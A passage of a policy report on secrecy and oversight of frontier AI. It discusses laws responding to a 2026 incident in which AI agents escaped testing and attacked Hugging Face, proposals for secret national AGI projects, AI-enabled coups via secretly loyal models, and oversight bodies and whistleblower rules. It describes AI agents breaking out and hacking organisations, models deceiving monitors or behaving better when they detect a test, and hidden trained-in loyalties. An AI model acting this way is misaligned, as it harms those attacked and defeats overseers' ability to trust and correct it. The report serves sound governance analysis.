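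The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal category for conduct that endangers the community. Neither accusation depends on whether the break-in met SB 53's definition of an incident. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue, which could cost it far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address it. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal emails and test records, and some may become public at trial, though the court could seal trade secrets.

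The EU's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. By early December the Commission was assessing the replies, which it has not published. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to people cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

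Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers the break-ins, because it excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI called one of its models an internal prototype that it never meant to release, which supports applying the exclusion. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on sale, also took part. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the two sides could argue over whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing once the agents escape onto the internet. The Commission's sources instead treat the failure as one of risk assessment during internal research.

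The timing may also be disputed, because the companies' duties began in August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even if the Commission wins on every point, it will have received its first answers about three months after the attack, and Article 78 will limit what it can share.

### The same test under a classified contract

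The laws can be applied to a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency hired OpenAI to measure its own models' hacking skills, under a classified contract that forbade any disclosure without the agency's consent. Nothing suggests that the government commissioned OpenAI's actual test. The analysis below is based on the laws' wording, and no court has ruled on such a case.

Hugging Face could still have published its report of 16 July, because it would not have signed the contract and its own server records are not government information. The public would have known that an AI agent had attacked the company, but OpenAI would have needed permission to say that the agent was its own. The agency might have let OpenAI tell Hugging Face privately so that the company could repair its systems, perhaps in return for a promise of secrecy. The public went five days without knowing who was responsible,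 and under the contract it could have gone years.

The rule against classifying information to spare anyone embarrassment would probably not have prevented this, because an account of the escape would also reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's network.

The contract would probably have changed little under SB 53, since the real break-in may not have required a report. It would have mattered more if agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way that clearly met the act's definition of a reportable incident. The company would normally have had to report it to California within 15 days, but a contract that banned all disclosure would cancel that duty. Because the exception covers the whole act, such a contract could also weaken the protection for employees who report dangers. The duty to warn of a threat to life within 24 hours would be more likely to still apply, since the company could warn a federal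 law enforcement agency without breaking the contract.

New York and Illinois would still require a report within 72 hours if their laws were in force. The company could send the date and a few unclassified sentences, but it could not give classified details to state officials who lack clearances. A customer or journalist would see nothing in any of the three states.

In Europe, OpenAI could have relied on the research exclusion and also argued that the test served only national security. The Commission could still have asked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was safe enough to sell to Europeans, but it would not have known about the best evidence.

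If the test had been classified, METR and Redwood Research would have needed cleared staff and the agency's permission to publish. In California's lawsuit, the federal government could have tried to keep the test records out of court by claiming state secrets. The people who told Reuters that OpenAI had missed the attack for a week may have risked their jobs, but someone who revealed the same fact about a classified test could risk prison.

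## Proposals to build advanced AI in a secret national project

If one classified contract could keep regulators from learning of an AI agent's escape, a fully secret project could hide much more. Some writers nonetheless want the United States to build its most advanced AI in such a project, perhaps with allies. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task, or superintelligence, AI far better than any human. No such project was publicly known by early December 2026. The Genesis Mission opens federal laboratories to AI companies but leaves frontier models in private hands.

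### The main designs

The best-known proposal is *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the US government would be running AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge, more or less voluntarily, and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, rather than be literally nationalised. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the chips and power. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. Aschenbrenner called this mainly a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option.

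Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The physicist Max Tegmark called the idea a "suicide race" (Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) sets out a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading chip and AI companies. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and the United States kept control. The partners would first train one model together as a pilot, then build larger computing clusters, and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects. The US government would make the final decisions but would have to consult allies and companies, who could withdraw.

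Belfield ranks a purely national project as the most secure and the allied partnership second, ahead of private companies. He ranks the partnership first on safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. One of his reasons is that a training run is harder to hide with many partners, so he deliberately gives up some secrecy in his design.

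Both designs would greatly change researchers' lives. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, a research institute, on which only the top two levels protect against determined states. When he wrote, no company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At the top levels, staff might have to be citizens, have no close relatives in hostile countries, and disclose their finances and drug use. They would work in windowless rooms without their phones and need permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive some people away. Aschenbrenner's list in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, adds data centres with no connection to outside networks, a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs, and constant attempts by the NSA to break in and find weaknesses.

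### The case for secrecy

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of billions of dollars of work. Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just as models become able to do AI research themselves. A rival state could then use thousands of copies to improve the model, and an American lead of years could vanish. He thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the systems safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force both sides to take less care over safety.

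Training methods may be as valuable as weights. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods let developers get about three times as much from the same chips each year. At that rate, two years of secret progress are worth roughly a tenfold increase in computing power, and a spy might learn the main ideas from one conversation. RAND points out that weights can be kept in one guarded place, while knowledge of methods is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Protecting methods therefore requires controlling people, so these proposals include vetting and restrictions on who may talk to whom.

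Private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the leading American developers "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by agents of the Chinese Communist Party. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably steal AGI weights even if private companies made an all-out effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could push the chance below 10%. The expert is unnamed and nobody can check the estimate, but a government project would plausibly be more secure, because a government can order intrusive vetting and threaten leakers with prison, which companies cannot do.

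Some AI capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that existing models can design working virus genomes and outperform human virologists at solving laboratory problems. If defences take longer to build than the next model, a period of secrecy could give vaccine makers and hospitals time to prepare.

Isolation also protects the outside world from the model. A site with no outside connection would have made the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face much harder. If one project had a clear lead, its managers could also delay a risky training run without a competitor overtaking them.

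These arguments are strong, but most support government help with security, which does not require a secret project. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that the NSA and CAISI explore how to protect companies' weights, and warns that this could take years. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It recommends that agencies share classified warnings with developers, help with vetting and invest in protections that no company would pay for alone. Some of its authors work for firms that sell such protection, a conflict of interest they disclose.

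*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. It argues that governments have taken control of the national security uses of every technology that greatly changed the balance of power between states. But its examples include telephone networks, which private companies built and the government later regulated. This history makes more state control likely, but it doesn't show that development will move into a secret national project.

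### Fewer people to check the evidence

A secret project would take much further the existing practice of internal deployment, which Stix and colleagues define as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Their main worry is that developers will use a system with hidden aims to help design its successors. The system could gain computing power and permissions inside the company while its overseers trusted its apparent good behaviour. They wrote about private companies, but noted that many of the dangers would remain if those companies merged into a government project. The problem may arise soon, since IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028.

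Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case against secrecy in April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that developers typically had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it, and expected them to hide AGI for longer. During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously. The decision-makers might have to judge whether a well-behaved model was only pretending, or whether to spend months on a new design whose reasoning they could monitor better. Officials would hesitate to ask outside experts, because each one could leak the secret.

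Made-up numbers can illustrate why the size of the group matters. Suppose 30 insiders independently examine a model, each with a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is about 45%. If 1,000 outsiders also look, each with a 0.2% chance because they see less, the chance that at least one outsider notices it is about 86%. Real reviewers are less independent, and a thousand people who run the same tests will share blind spots. But outsiders can also bring different assumptions and correct the insiders' account, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

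Small secret groups sometimes get hard questions right. Kokotajlo recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A few colleagues did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. But they could rely on well-understood physics, and nobody has comparable equations for predicting what aims a model will learn in training.

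### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Belfield offers some Cold War evidence that secrecy leads to bad judgements. He says secrecy helped cause two American panics, over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and a Soviet fear of falling behind on biological weapons. All three encouraged arms races.

In the mid-1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers much faster than the United States. Secret flights by U-2 spy planes, which began in 1956, found no such buildup. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted this but did not want to reveal what the U-2 had photographed, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. By September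 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

The comparison to the missile gap works best for fears about a rival. If officials wrongly believed that China was about to build superintelligence, secrecy would keep most people who could correct them from seeing the evidence, and the project might skip safety tests to stay ahead. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, and an AI project could train several generations of models in that time.

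The comparison is weaker evidence of how a project would judge its own models. American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles mainly because Soviet secrecy kept them from inspecting the missiles, whereas a project could test its own systems every day. Secret work also corrected the error, when classified satellites photographed the launch sites. An AI project would have no equivalent, though, because no single observation shows that a model is safe.

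The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, tended to give high estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones. These rival agencies had access to the same secrets, so they could dispute each other's conclusions. A single merged AI project might have no such rival. Belfield's remedies include a culture of internal debate, whistleblower protection, and strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

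### Warnings and compartments

Kokotajlo expects a project's leaders to involve the president early, even if the leaders have bad intentions. Otherwise, an employee who warned the White House might get the project shut down. If the leaders had already told the president that the technology was vital and that China must not get it, the president's first thought about that employee would be "Traitor!" The White House could then help discredit the warning.

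This would be an extreme form of mutual shielding. The president's control of classified information would protect the project's leaders from public criticism, and the project's secrecy would keep Congress from seeing what the president did with the AI. Kokotajlo is predicting motives, and a president also has a strong reason to listen to warnings, since a system that escaped control would threaten the White House too. But a president without technical knowledge might be unable to tell a sound warning from a disgruntled employee's complaint, and would have few independent experts to ask.

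Good procedures would help a secret project handle warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes some, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. An employee who disagreed with a decision could send a representative to argue the case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system dating from 1959 that in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Warnings therefore need not be slow in a secret project, but it is harder to ensure that the people who receive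 them will act.

Compartments, which restrict each employee to the information needed for a particular job, can also keep people from recognizing warning signs. Suppose one team notices that a model behaves better when its prompts mention a test, and another team finds short gaps in the logs of the model's activity. Each finding might seem minor, but together they would suggest that the model was hiding something. If neither team can read the other's reports, nobody might make the connection.

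Aschenbrenner wants "rigid information siloing" mainly to protect methods, which he thinks only a few dozen people at each company need to know in detail. A project could keep those people apart from everyone else and still let all its safety staff read each other's findings. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that safety teams meet regularly to compare results. But a finding often makes little sense without the method behind it, so managers would repeatedly have to decide how much to reveal.

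### Control by a small group

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how a few people, or even one, might use advanced AI to seize power. Their scenarios require systems far more capable than those of 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to try. They identify three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would not depend on their consent.
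- **Secret loyalties.** A company's head could have its AI research systems train the next generation to serve that person covertly. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until the military was using such systems.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves, citing security, and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a single central project would make secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely. Today one company's model can be used to check another's, but no outsider could properly audit a project that was years ahead of everyone else. Without competitors for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. If the government bought all its AI from that project, one hidden flaw would affect all of it.

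Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks private AI executives could become powerful enough to overthrow the government, and he trusts the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts a company's board. Much of the disagreement is over whether those checks would still work once AI is advanced enough. A general's refusal protects nobody if obedient machines can carry out the order instead. His argument is therefore stronger for the project's early years, while people still do most of the work, than for the period after AI systems have replaced them.

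Tight security can also make a coup harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review all the code used in training, and that developers record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can detect tampering. These measures must also apply to the most senior people, who in a secret project would often decide who gets an exception. The researchers would avoid centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks, such as a race between companies or the theft of weights.

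*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* was written by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI. The paper rates a US national project as low-risk for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, but high-risk for war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule. It rates light regulation of private companies as high-risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium-risk for war and authoritarian rule. By these ratings, a national project would make it harder for outsiders to get dangerous AI, but would not make the AI easier to control.

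### Closed weights and open safety evidence

Kokotajlo once thought openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. He now proposes to keep the weights closed and open up the evidence about safety. Companies would publish their best internal test scores and a "safety case", a document explaining why they think their systems will not endanger the public. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models used only internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without approval.

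His main argument is that secrecy hides more from citizens than from spies. Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union learned its secrets from several people, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the bomb. If China is likely to learn what American systems can do anyway, publishing the same facts would do little additional harm.

That argument depends on security being poor. If a project kept Chinese spies out, Beijing would learn something new from its published scores and might respond by sabotaging a data centre. Giving 10,000 people access also makes the model easier to attack, because, as CSET notes, a model is hard to protect when many untrusted people are using it. A rival could train its own model to imitate the answers. Some safety cases would also have to explain secret training methods, since a claim that a technique prevents deception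 means little if nobody knows what the technique is.

The compromise is still possible, because developers can monitor outside researchers, limit how much those researchers use a model and describe sensitive methods only to auditors. IFP recommended a similar combination in 2026, after more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It wants agencies to develop and test stronger protection for weights, and companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which includes the same proposals, says some sensitive information may be suitable only for the government but generally favours public disclosure.

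Davidson and colleagues add that when something is too dangerous to publish, several independent groups should still see it, including legislators from all the main parties. Applied to the material that a project would produce, their approach suggests roughly this division:

| Material | The public | Cleared legislators and independent auditors | The project's safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use of released models only | Auditors run tests on the secure site and take no copies | Approved, logged experiments |
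| Training methods | A general description | Auditors see the full methods and data; legislators get their conclusions | Details of any model they assess |
| Evaluation results | Scores and the tests' limits, without instructions that would help an attacker | Full results | Full results from every team |
| Incident reports | What happened, the harm and the repair, once publication is safe | The full report immediately | The full report immediately |
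| Model instructions | Full text for civilian products, redacted text for military ones | Full text | Full text |

The case for secrecy is clearest for weights, because the public would learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers, while a thief would get the model itself. Once a flaw has been repaired, a report of the incident it caused is usually more useful to the public than to an attacker. The model's instructions, the written rules that developers train it to follow, deserve more openness than they might seem to. An order to favour a particular leader or party could be a single sentence, which any reader would notice if the instructions were published.

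But a secret loyalty might never appear in the instructions, because someone could put it in the training data instead. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. It is therefore hardest to decide who should see the training methods. They are among the secrets most worth stealing, but an auditor who cannot see them may miss a secret loyalty.

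## Proposals for overseers who can see the secrets

An auditor could search a model's training data for signs of a hidden loyalty without making that data public. Other proposals would give legislators, judges or independent evaluators similar access to classified uses of AI and to companies' private test results. These overseers need enough access to find problems, freedom to report them to someone who can act, and protection from being fired if their findings anger powerful people.

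### Reports to Congress

Ashley Deeks, who wrote about the "double black box", would start with Congress. According to Patel's review of the book, Deeks proposes a framework statute, a law that sets general rules for a whole field, for high-risk national security AI. The statute would ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons and create a joint committee on AI. For other high-risk uses, it would restrict what agencies may do and require them to report to Congress.

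Deeks borrows the reporting duties from existing laws. For a covert action, such as secretly arming a foreign group, the president must sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees. The committees cannot veto the action, but members can object in private and Congress can refuse to fund it. When American forces enter hostilities, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours.

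Patel thinks such reports would improve on the present situation but doubts that the model fits AI. A covert action is a distinct event that somebody decides on, whereas a system that supports commanders may run continuously. If a system assessed 2,000 possible targets a day, a notice for each would give the committee 730,000 a year, but a disastrous week could go unnoticed in a single annual report. Congress would have to choose what would trigger a report, such as a new type of mission, an error rate above an agreed level, or a civilian death.

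Patel also asks whether members should see the data that goes into and comes out of a system, or only a list of that data, and whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand it. Few members or staff could evaluate such material today. A joint committee could hire people who can, but Deeks herself warns that Congress may not be very interested in oversight, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

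### The lost inventories

A committee can't ask about an AI system it doesn't know exists. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, was meant to make agencies track their own systems. The accompanying White House *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI that agencies bought as well as AI they built. It prohibited some uses, set minimum safety practices for "high-impact" uses, and required agencies to keep an inventory of the high-impact ones, as FedScoop reported. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2024), said the department was building an internal list of its AI uses.

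The memorandum did not require agencies to publish the inventories, but Patel suggested that they review the lists for declassification or publish unclassified summaries. An agency might disclose that it had eleven systems that help choose targets and had not finished testing two of them. This would reveal very little to an adversary but would let a committee ask about the unfinished testing.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum along with "associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent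 list of banned uses or required safeguards.

A replacement may exist, because the new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue both a governance policy with "implementation and reporting requirements" and a classified annex. The policy does not seem to have been published by early December, so outsiders do not know whether agencies still have to keep inventories. Civilian inventories do not fill the gap, because the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to leave out AI in national security systems and AI used within the intelligence community.

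The June memorandum also limits what a developer can do about misuse. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have good reason to want this rule, but it prevents a developer who discovers misuse from switching the system off. The developer can still complain or decline future work.

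### A secret court and a depleted board

The United States has some experience with overseers who read classified files. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review surveillance requests in secret, usually with only the government's lawyers present. The court can refuse a request or demand changes. In 2011 it found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of domestic messages from Americans each year, and that part of the agency's procedure was unconstitutional. The judge also complained that the government had substantially misdescribed a major programme for the third time in under three years.

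The court could therefore stop surveillance, but it depended on what the government told it. From 2006 it approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the public learned about only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. In 2015 Congress required officials to review the court's significant opinions for release, and it allowed the court to hear from outside experts in novel cases. Patel says the declassified opinions have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies follow the rules. She infers that the government could release more about national security AI than people commonly assume.

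Deeks expects the court to ask about training data and error rates when an agency relies on AI in a surveillance request. Patel is less sure that it will, and wants Congress to require agencies to supply this information. She also wants the court to examine AI used under Section 702, a programme that targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024 without individual court orders. Either way, the judge could learn only what the developer had told the agency.

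Deeks also suggests an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has five seats and can read classified files but can only recommend changes. In January 2014 that board published a report on the bulk collection of phone records. A majority of members concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and the board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Some of the credit belongs to Snowden's leak, which had already made the programme widely known, but the board's access to the files let it test the government's claims that the programme was useful.

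The board also shows how easily a president can disable an overseer. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. Patel, writing in July 2025, still considered an independent body with classified access "critical" and noted that the board had recently reported on facial recognition at airports. To cover national security AI, the board would need a much wider mission, more money, and members whom the president could not easily dismiss.

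### The two bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have written two proposals that would give outsiders access to the companies. The first, a discussion draft in June, was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would override some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

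The narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as drawn from the draft. The bill was pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

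Both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses and the developer hires.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a verifier | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the verifier may see | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The same |
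| Who receives the report | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and the company at the same time |
| If a catastrophe seems imminent | The verifier tells the attorney general within seven days | The verifier tells the commerce secretary within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a model | No emergency power; the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction | The secretary can suspend development, release or internal use |
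| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continues. Congress would have to receive each order within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers a more predictable process than June's sudden export controls on two Claude models.

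Verifiers would also have more independence than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report subject to the company's veto. A developer could not soften a verifier's report before officials saw it, and the verifier would have to describe any limits on its access. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and federal or state attorneys general could ask the under secretary to review redactions that seem too broad. The full reports would be exempt from FOIA.

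The June draft is weaker here. It bars CAISI from publishing information that a company shares under the centre's general duties unless the company consents, and it bars any government from using that information to regulate the company. A company might share more on these terms. But if CAISI learned of a fault this way, the company could keep it from the public, and regulators could not legally act on what the centre had learned. The ban on regulatory use may also conflict with another part of the draft, which lets CAISI refer audit findings for enforcement.

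Neither bill does much about the government's own conduct. Both exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay its public report on a model that it supplies under secrecy for security reasons, if it sends the report to the under secretary. That is better than California's SB 53, which a federal contract can override entirely, because an official outside the Pentagon would at least see the report. But the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, who has no power over the Pentagon. The bill also does not provide for verifiers to get security clearances.

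These proposals would mainly give Deeks's committee access to agencies' records and the verifiers access to companies' records. Congress could connect the two groups by giving some of the verifiers' staff security clearances and letting the joint committee question them in closed session. If the Pentagon told the committee that a model was reliable, the committee could check that claim with someone who had read the developer's tests.

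### Voluntary auditors and resident evaluators

Companies have also promised to accept more scrutiny without a law. On 29 September 2026 a group of them and President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

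The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards come out. An internal team sees the most and can raise a concern earliest, but it works for the people it checks. An outside auditor is more independent, though under a voluntary scheme the company can negotiate what the auditor sees and publishes. The accord will be much more useful if the standards set those terms for every company and let auditors report serious dangers to the government without the company's permission.

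In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the companies, and lets the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators inside a company could watch how it uses a model that it never releases, which a test shortly before release would miss. They could also notice when managers ignore a warning. To inspect classified work under a government contract, they would need security clearances and the right to enter the rooms where cleared staff do that work.

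### An engineer with two duties of secrecy

Until such overseers exist, Congress and the public depend heavily on employees. For example, an engineer at an AI company who has a security clearance and helps a military command use the company's model might notice that the model leaves out doubts when it summarises evidence about possible targets. The company's non-disclosure agreement covers how the model works, and the clearance brings a lasting duty to protect anything classified about the mission. The company can release the engineer from the agreement, but not from the duty to protect classified information.

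Three sets of existing rules protect some reports:

| Rules | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who can act |
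| The defence contractor law, section 4701 of title 10 | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste on a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, the GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, and company managers who investigate |
| Intelligence community rules | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies | Similar wrongdoing, including "urgent concerns" about intelligence activities | Inspectors general, agency heads, and the intelligence committees by set procedures |

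None of these rules protects someone who gives classified information to a journalist, which can be a crime. They also leave gaps in protection for the engineer's report. SB 53 protects only staff with certain safety duties, so an engineer who installs software may not qualify. A model that misleads an analyst may not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The state attorney general's office may have nobody cleared to hear the details.

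The contractor law fits better because it covers dangers even when no one has broken a law. But it gives no new right to reveal classified information, so the engineer must find a cleared recipient and a secure way to reach them. It also excludes disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities, or about anything an employee discovers while working for such an agency. An engineer could therefore lose the law's protection by moving from an Army project to one for the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Congress wrote the law for contracts and grants, so a court might have to decide whether it covers the "other transactions" that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in 2025.

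On an intelligence project, an engineer can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found the complaint urgent and credible. Congress received it only after a public dispute. The rules forbid retaliation, but the executive branch handles most of the enforcement. Losing a clearance can end a career, and judges rarely second-guess decisions about clearances.

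The Great American AI Act draft would add whistleblower protection that no company agreement could remove. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and a worker who wins a case could get the job back with double back pay. The draft mainly protects reports of violations of federal law, but few federal laws set safety requirements for frontier models. It also refers to disclosures protected under a statute for federal employees, including reports of substantial dangers to the public, but it is unclear how that would apply to an engineer at a private company.

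The FRONTIER Act leaves all this out. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, but it would not stop the employer from retaliating. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. SB 53's employee protections would probably survive because they are not among the subjects the bill lists for override.

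Congress could close most of these gaps by protecting anyone who reports a serious AI danger, even if no law has been broken, and by naming a cleared office that must accept the report. That office should be able to inform the intelligence and defence committees without going through the agency head, who may be the subject of the complaint.

### Capture, cost and leaks

Overseers can grow too close to the companies they watch. American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had often become too deferential. OpenAI supports independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. But a company's support for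 a rule doesn't mean the rule is bad, since an honest company also gains when its rivals have to prove their claims.

The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly GAO reports on the verifiers' independence. It also gives verifiers a reason to speak up, because a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. However, the developer still chooses the verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

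Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the sponsors say the bill covers only a "handful" of developers. Suppose a verifier needs 50 specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, for a total of $25 million. A company that barely met the bill's spending threshold for verification would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the review would add less than 1%. Delay could cost far more, particularly the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline. The bill avoids most of that cost because verifiers work alongside the developer and releases do not have to wait for their approval.

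Each new person who sees a secret might leak it. If everyone with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, adding 20 overseers to 2,000 employees who already know the secret raises the chance of a leak that year from about 86.5% to 86.7%. If only 30 people know it, the same 20 overseers raise the chance from about 3% to 5%. This objection to adding overseers is therefore serious for a few closely guarded training methods, but weak for contracts or incident reports that hundreds of people have read. Requiring overseers to read the most sensitive material on site, as Illinois lets companies do, would reduce the risk. Snowden worked for an NSA contractor, not for the court or the board that oversaw the phone records programme.
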